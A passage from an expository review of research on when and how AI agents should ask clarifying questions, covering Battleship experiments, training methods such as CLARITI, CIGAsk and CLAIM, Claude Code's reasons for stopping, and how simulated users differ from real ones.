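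- **Timing:** The program compares the chance of a hit now with the expected chance after an answer, multiplied by 0.95. If the best shot has a 40% chance now and would have a 50% chance after the answer, it asks, because 47.5% is more than 40%.

The table shows the results. The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a player finds the ships and wastes few shots. With an assumed error rate of 10%, each question can again yield at most 0.53 bits.

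| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.35 |
| Program that only shoots | 0.614 | 0 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.24 |
| Llama, program picks questions | 0.393 | 14.8 | 0.47 |
| Llama, program picks shots | 0.685 | 14.3 | 0.27 |
| Llama, program picks both | 0.741 | 13.9 | 0.48 |
| Llama, program picks both and the timing | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0.49 |
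| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 14.1 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o, program picks questions | 0.471 | 14.3 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, program picks both and the timing | 0.782 | 15.0 | 0.51 |

Better questions nearly doubled the information that Llama received, but they raised its score by only 0.026 when Llama chose the shots. Letting the program choose the shots made a much bigger difference, partly because the program aims better. It scored 0.614 without asking any questions. Better questions also helped more when the program interpreted the answers and chose the shots, raising Llama's score by 0.056.

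People did no better than the program that never asked, even though their questions were more informative than those either model asked without help. They may have had trouble combining several answers to work out what the board looked like. With all three kinds of help, Llama beat people in 82% of matched comparisons.

GPT-5 scored 0.716 without help and 0.722 when the program chose both its questions and its shots. Grand and colleagues suggest that the model may already have been doing something similar internally. So a strong model from 2025 could use answers well on a small board with clear rules. The planning tasks from 2026 are difficult for a different reason, because the agent has to discover which facts would change its plan.

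In longer tasks, models also misread answers or fail to act on them. Pu and colleagues used a language model to check for faults in the attempts where an agent asked a question. The table shows the percentage of those attempts with each fault.

| Model | Poorly formed question | Wrong target | Unnecessary question | Needed question not asked | Misread answer | Answer not used properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
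| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63 | 39 | 15 | 25 | 13 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52 | 36 | 12 | 27 | 12 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 47 | 38 | 21 | 30 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 46 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 35 | 8 | 31 | 8 | 12 |

Agents made mistakes more often when choosing a question than when using the answer. The most common fault was combining several questions into one, though this isn't always a mistake, since it saves the principal an interruption. The table leaves out attempts where the agent asked nothing, so it understates how often agents failed to ask a question they needed to.

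### Rewarding questions that users can answer

Three projects from 2026 trained small models to ask better questions. They differ mainly in how they decide that a question was good.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, a version of Qwen3 8B that writes questions about a bug report before a separate agent starts work. It first learned from 3,000 examples. It then practiced on 1,000 other reports, with a larger model scoring each set of questions in four steps:

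1. What share of the questions does the report leave unanswered?
2. What share are specific to this report and different from one another?
3. What share could the user answer from the complete report?
4. How important is the information they ask for, according to the Shapley values?

The reward is the average of the four scores. A set of questions that does badly at one step gets no points for the later steps, which prevents a model from collecting points by asking easy questions about things it has just read. The scoring also avoids running the coding agent, which can take 30 steps, for every set of questions.

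The results come from 250 shortened bug reports, with GPT-5 playing the user.

| Who asks | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody (complete report) | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 and fixed about as many bugs, with a lead of only three reports. It recovered three quarters of the performance the agent had lost because of missing information. About 26% of its questions were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

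Without the answerability step in training, success fell to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. Their other results make this less certain. The version trained only on examples scored slightly higher on answerability than the finished model (0.382 versus 0.373), yet it fixed only 24.2% of the bugs. It also asked half as many questions, so it may have learned too little.

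### Rewarding questions by what the answer changes

CIGAsk, which Li, Wu and Meng (2026) describe in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, scores a question by its effect on the final answer. Suppose a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" and the company's table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. Training then works as follows:

1. The model asks, "Which period are you asking about?" A user simulator that knows the intended question replies, "2019."
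2. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with this reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed.
3. The question earns the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, multiplied by 0.3. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33.
4. The model gives its final answer and earns up to 1 point for how closely the words match the correct one.

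A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" gets little or no reward, because the reply doesn't make the correct answer more likely. If the frozen copy's probabilities were accurate, the average of the logarithm in step 3 would be the expected information gain about the answer. CIGAsk instead measures the gain after a real reply, using a correct answer that only the training program knows.

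This reward can't teach a model to ask if it never tries, so a second one covers the decision itself:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The main test, PACIFIC, has 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. All the versions below started from Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4o played the user.

| Training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
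|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Plus reward for useful replies | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Plus reward for the decision to ask | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Plus both | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The decision reward made the model ask, and the reply reward made its questions more useful. The answer score fell to 0.607 when the model being trained, rather than the frozen copy, scored its questions.

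Most of the model's questions would be unnecessary, because only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous and the model asks questions on 26% of the clear ones. In 100 requests, it would ask questions on about 22 clear ones and 14 ambiguous ones. The same training led to far fewer unnecessary questions with Gemma 2 9B, which asked questions on about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones. Li and colleagues report one training run per version, so chance may explain some of these differences.

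### Using disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

CIGAsk needs correct answers and labels that say which requests are ambiguous. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, avoid both by comparing the answers of several models. If a request is clear, different models should give similar answers. They build each training example in five steps:

1. Five language models answer the request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The entropy of the groups measures the disagreement.
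2. Any disagreement among the five counts as a sign of ambiguity. Another model judges separately whether the request is complete, and a further check settles any conflict.
3. If the request needs clarification, DeepSeek-V3 writes three questions and imagines the user's reply to each.
4. The five models answer the request again with each imagined reply.
5. The question that reduces the entropy the most becomes the training example.

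Suppose three models recommend cafés in London, England, and two recommend cafés in London, Ontario. The entropy of this split is 0.97 bits. If all five agree after a reply to "Which London?", the question reduces the entropy by 0.97 bits. If they still split four to one after a reply to a question about price, that question reduces it by only 0.25 bits.

Disagreement is an imperfect signal. Five models may disagree because a question is hard, or agree because they all make the same unjustified assumption. The two judgments in step 2 conflicted for 52% of the training requests, so the final label often depended on the extra check. The gain also relies on a single imagined reply, whereas expected information gain averages over all possible replies.

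Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of these examples and then refined it with reinforcement learning. On three test sets, the resulting model, CLAIM, correctly decided whether to ask a clarifying question 82%, 87% and 65% of the time. ClariLM, an earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples, scored 81%, 90% and 64%. In the second test set, 88% of requests need clarification, so a model that always asked would score 88%, slightly higher than CLAIM. In the third, half of the requests need clarification, so guessing would score 50%.

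Choosing questions by their effect on disagreement helped. On the first test set, a version of the model trained this way asked about the right missing detail in 55% of cases, compared with 43% for one trained without this step.

### Training a model or calculating at run time

An assistant can learn in advance how to ask questions, as these three models did, or calculate the value of each question during the conversation, as the Battleship program does.

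| Method | Preparation | Work for each question | Evidence from new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARITI | 3,000 examples and 1,000 practice reports | One small model writes the questions | Worked on new software projects, but still on bug reports |
| CIGAsk | About 1,300 example conversations and 15,087 labeled requests | One small model | Retrained for each main test; rarely asked on ordinary trivia |
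| CLAIM | About 10,000 generated examples | One small model | Mixed results on three outside test sets |
| Battleship program | A handwritten program that generates possible boards | Up to ten questions, each run on the sampled boards | Needed a new set-up for the game Guess Who?, where it also helped |

With training, most of the computation happens before anyone uses the system. CLAIM makes up to 25 model calls to build one training example, but only one call when someone uses it. CIGAsk's 7B model took about 22 hours to train on eight H100 processors. BED-LLM needs no training examples, but it makes dozens of model calls for every question.

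Adding run-time calculation to a model can cost less than using a stronger model. In Battleship, Llama with this calculation beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched comparisons at about 1% of the cost. This required a program that could generate valid boards, and nobody has an equivalent program for most requests in ordinary language.

Calculating whether to ask is more flexible when the stakes change. The rule that Dong and colleagues tested can use a new penalty per question immediately, while CIGAsk's preference for asking is set during training. Li and colleagues advise anyone deploying the method to adjust the decision reward for their users.

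A trained model can also outperform the procedure that produced its training data. When Yang and colleagues ran CLAIM's whole procedure directly on the three sets of test requests, it decided correctly for 72%, 85% and 60% of the requests, less often than the trained model on every set. Training on many examples may have averaged out some of the procedure's errors.

Training therefore seems better for common tasks with many examples. Calculation makes more sense when the task is unusual, mistakes have serious consequences, or the time or effort a question takes varies a lot.

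### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also had Claude classify the reasons why Claude Code stopped, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
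| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in eight of Claude Code's stops was explicitly about an unclear request, although asking the user to choose between approaches can also reveal what they want. In 32% of interruptions, people stepped in to correct Claude Code or supply missing technical context, which suggests that it sometimes asked too little. It could have requested some of that context, though it probably could not have foreseen all of it.

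Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, so they predate the current models. In an article on trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes the underlying problem as distinguishing missing information that an agent can find through research from preferences that only the user can settle.

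### Do simulated users answer like people?

User simulators answered the questions in most of these experiments. Tang and colleagues checked how much this matters by having 19 people act as the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of their planning tasks. The agent was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They also ran each of the 22 tasks three times with an ordinary simulator.

| | People | Ordinary simulator |
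|---|---|---|
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the fact needed to correct it | 43% | 7% |
| First plan impossible to carry out | 33% | 48% |
| Final plan impossible to carry out | 8% | 6% |

The biggest difference is that people often rejected a plan without supplying the fact that would have fixed it, while the simulator nearly always supplied that fact. An experiment with an ordinary simulator can therefore make acting first and being corrected look easier than it is. The final results were still similar, perhaps because the agent can learn from a rejection alone that it should keep looking. There were 6 failures in 79 sessions and 4 in 66, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

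First plans failed less often with people than with the simulator, possibly because the simulator strictly enforced the rule against general questions, while people had only been asked to follow it.

Tang and colleagues then adjusted their simulator to match the human replies more closely. Individual scores changed in both directions, but missing information caused far more failed first plans with either simulator. An effect this large probably carries over to people. Small differences between models and exact numbers of questions or corrections are much less reliable. The same caution applies to REVOIR, because human readers often disagreed when its simulated user rejected an answer.

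People also give answers that a simulator with strict instructions would not. In Battleship, human partners answered 92.5% of questions correctly, and at least one wrong answer was helpful. When a captain asked whether the orange ship was vertical, the partner wrongly said yes, and the captain's next shot hit the green ship.

In CLAIM's evaluation, experts and ordinary users preferred its responses to those of most other models, though ties were more common against the larger ones. They compared pairs of responses to other people's requests, so they didn't have to answer the models' questions or rely on the results.

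CIGAsk has no comparable test with people. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as the simulated user, the answer score fell only slightly, from 0.795 to 0.783. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it fell to 0.677, and that simulator's reply matched the intended question in only one of the eight ambiguous cases checked. So the method can work with a different simulator if it answers accurately. But Li and colleagues instructed the simulator to reveal only the one detail requested, in under 20 words, and to push back on vague questions. A model trained this way learns that "Could you tell me more?" never works, although many people would answer it with the information the model needs.
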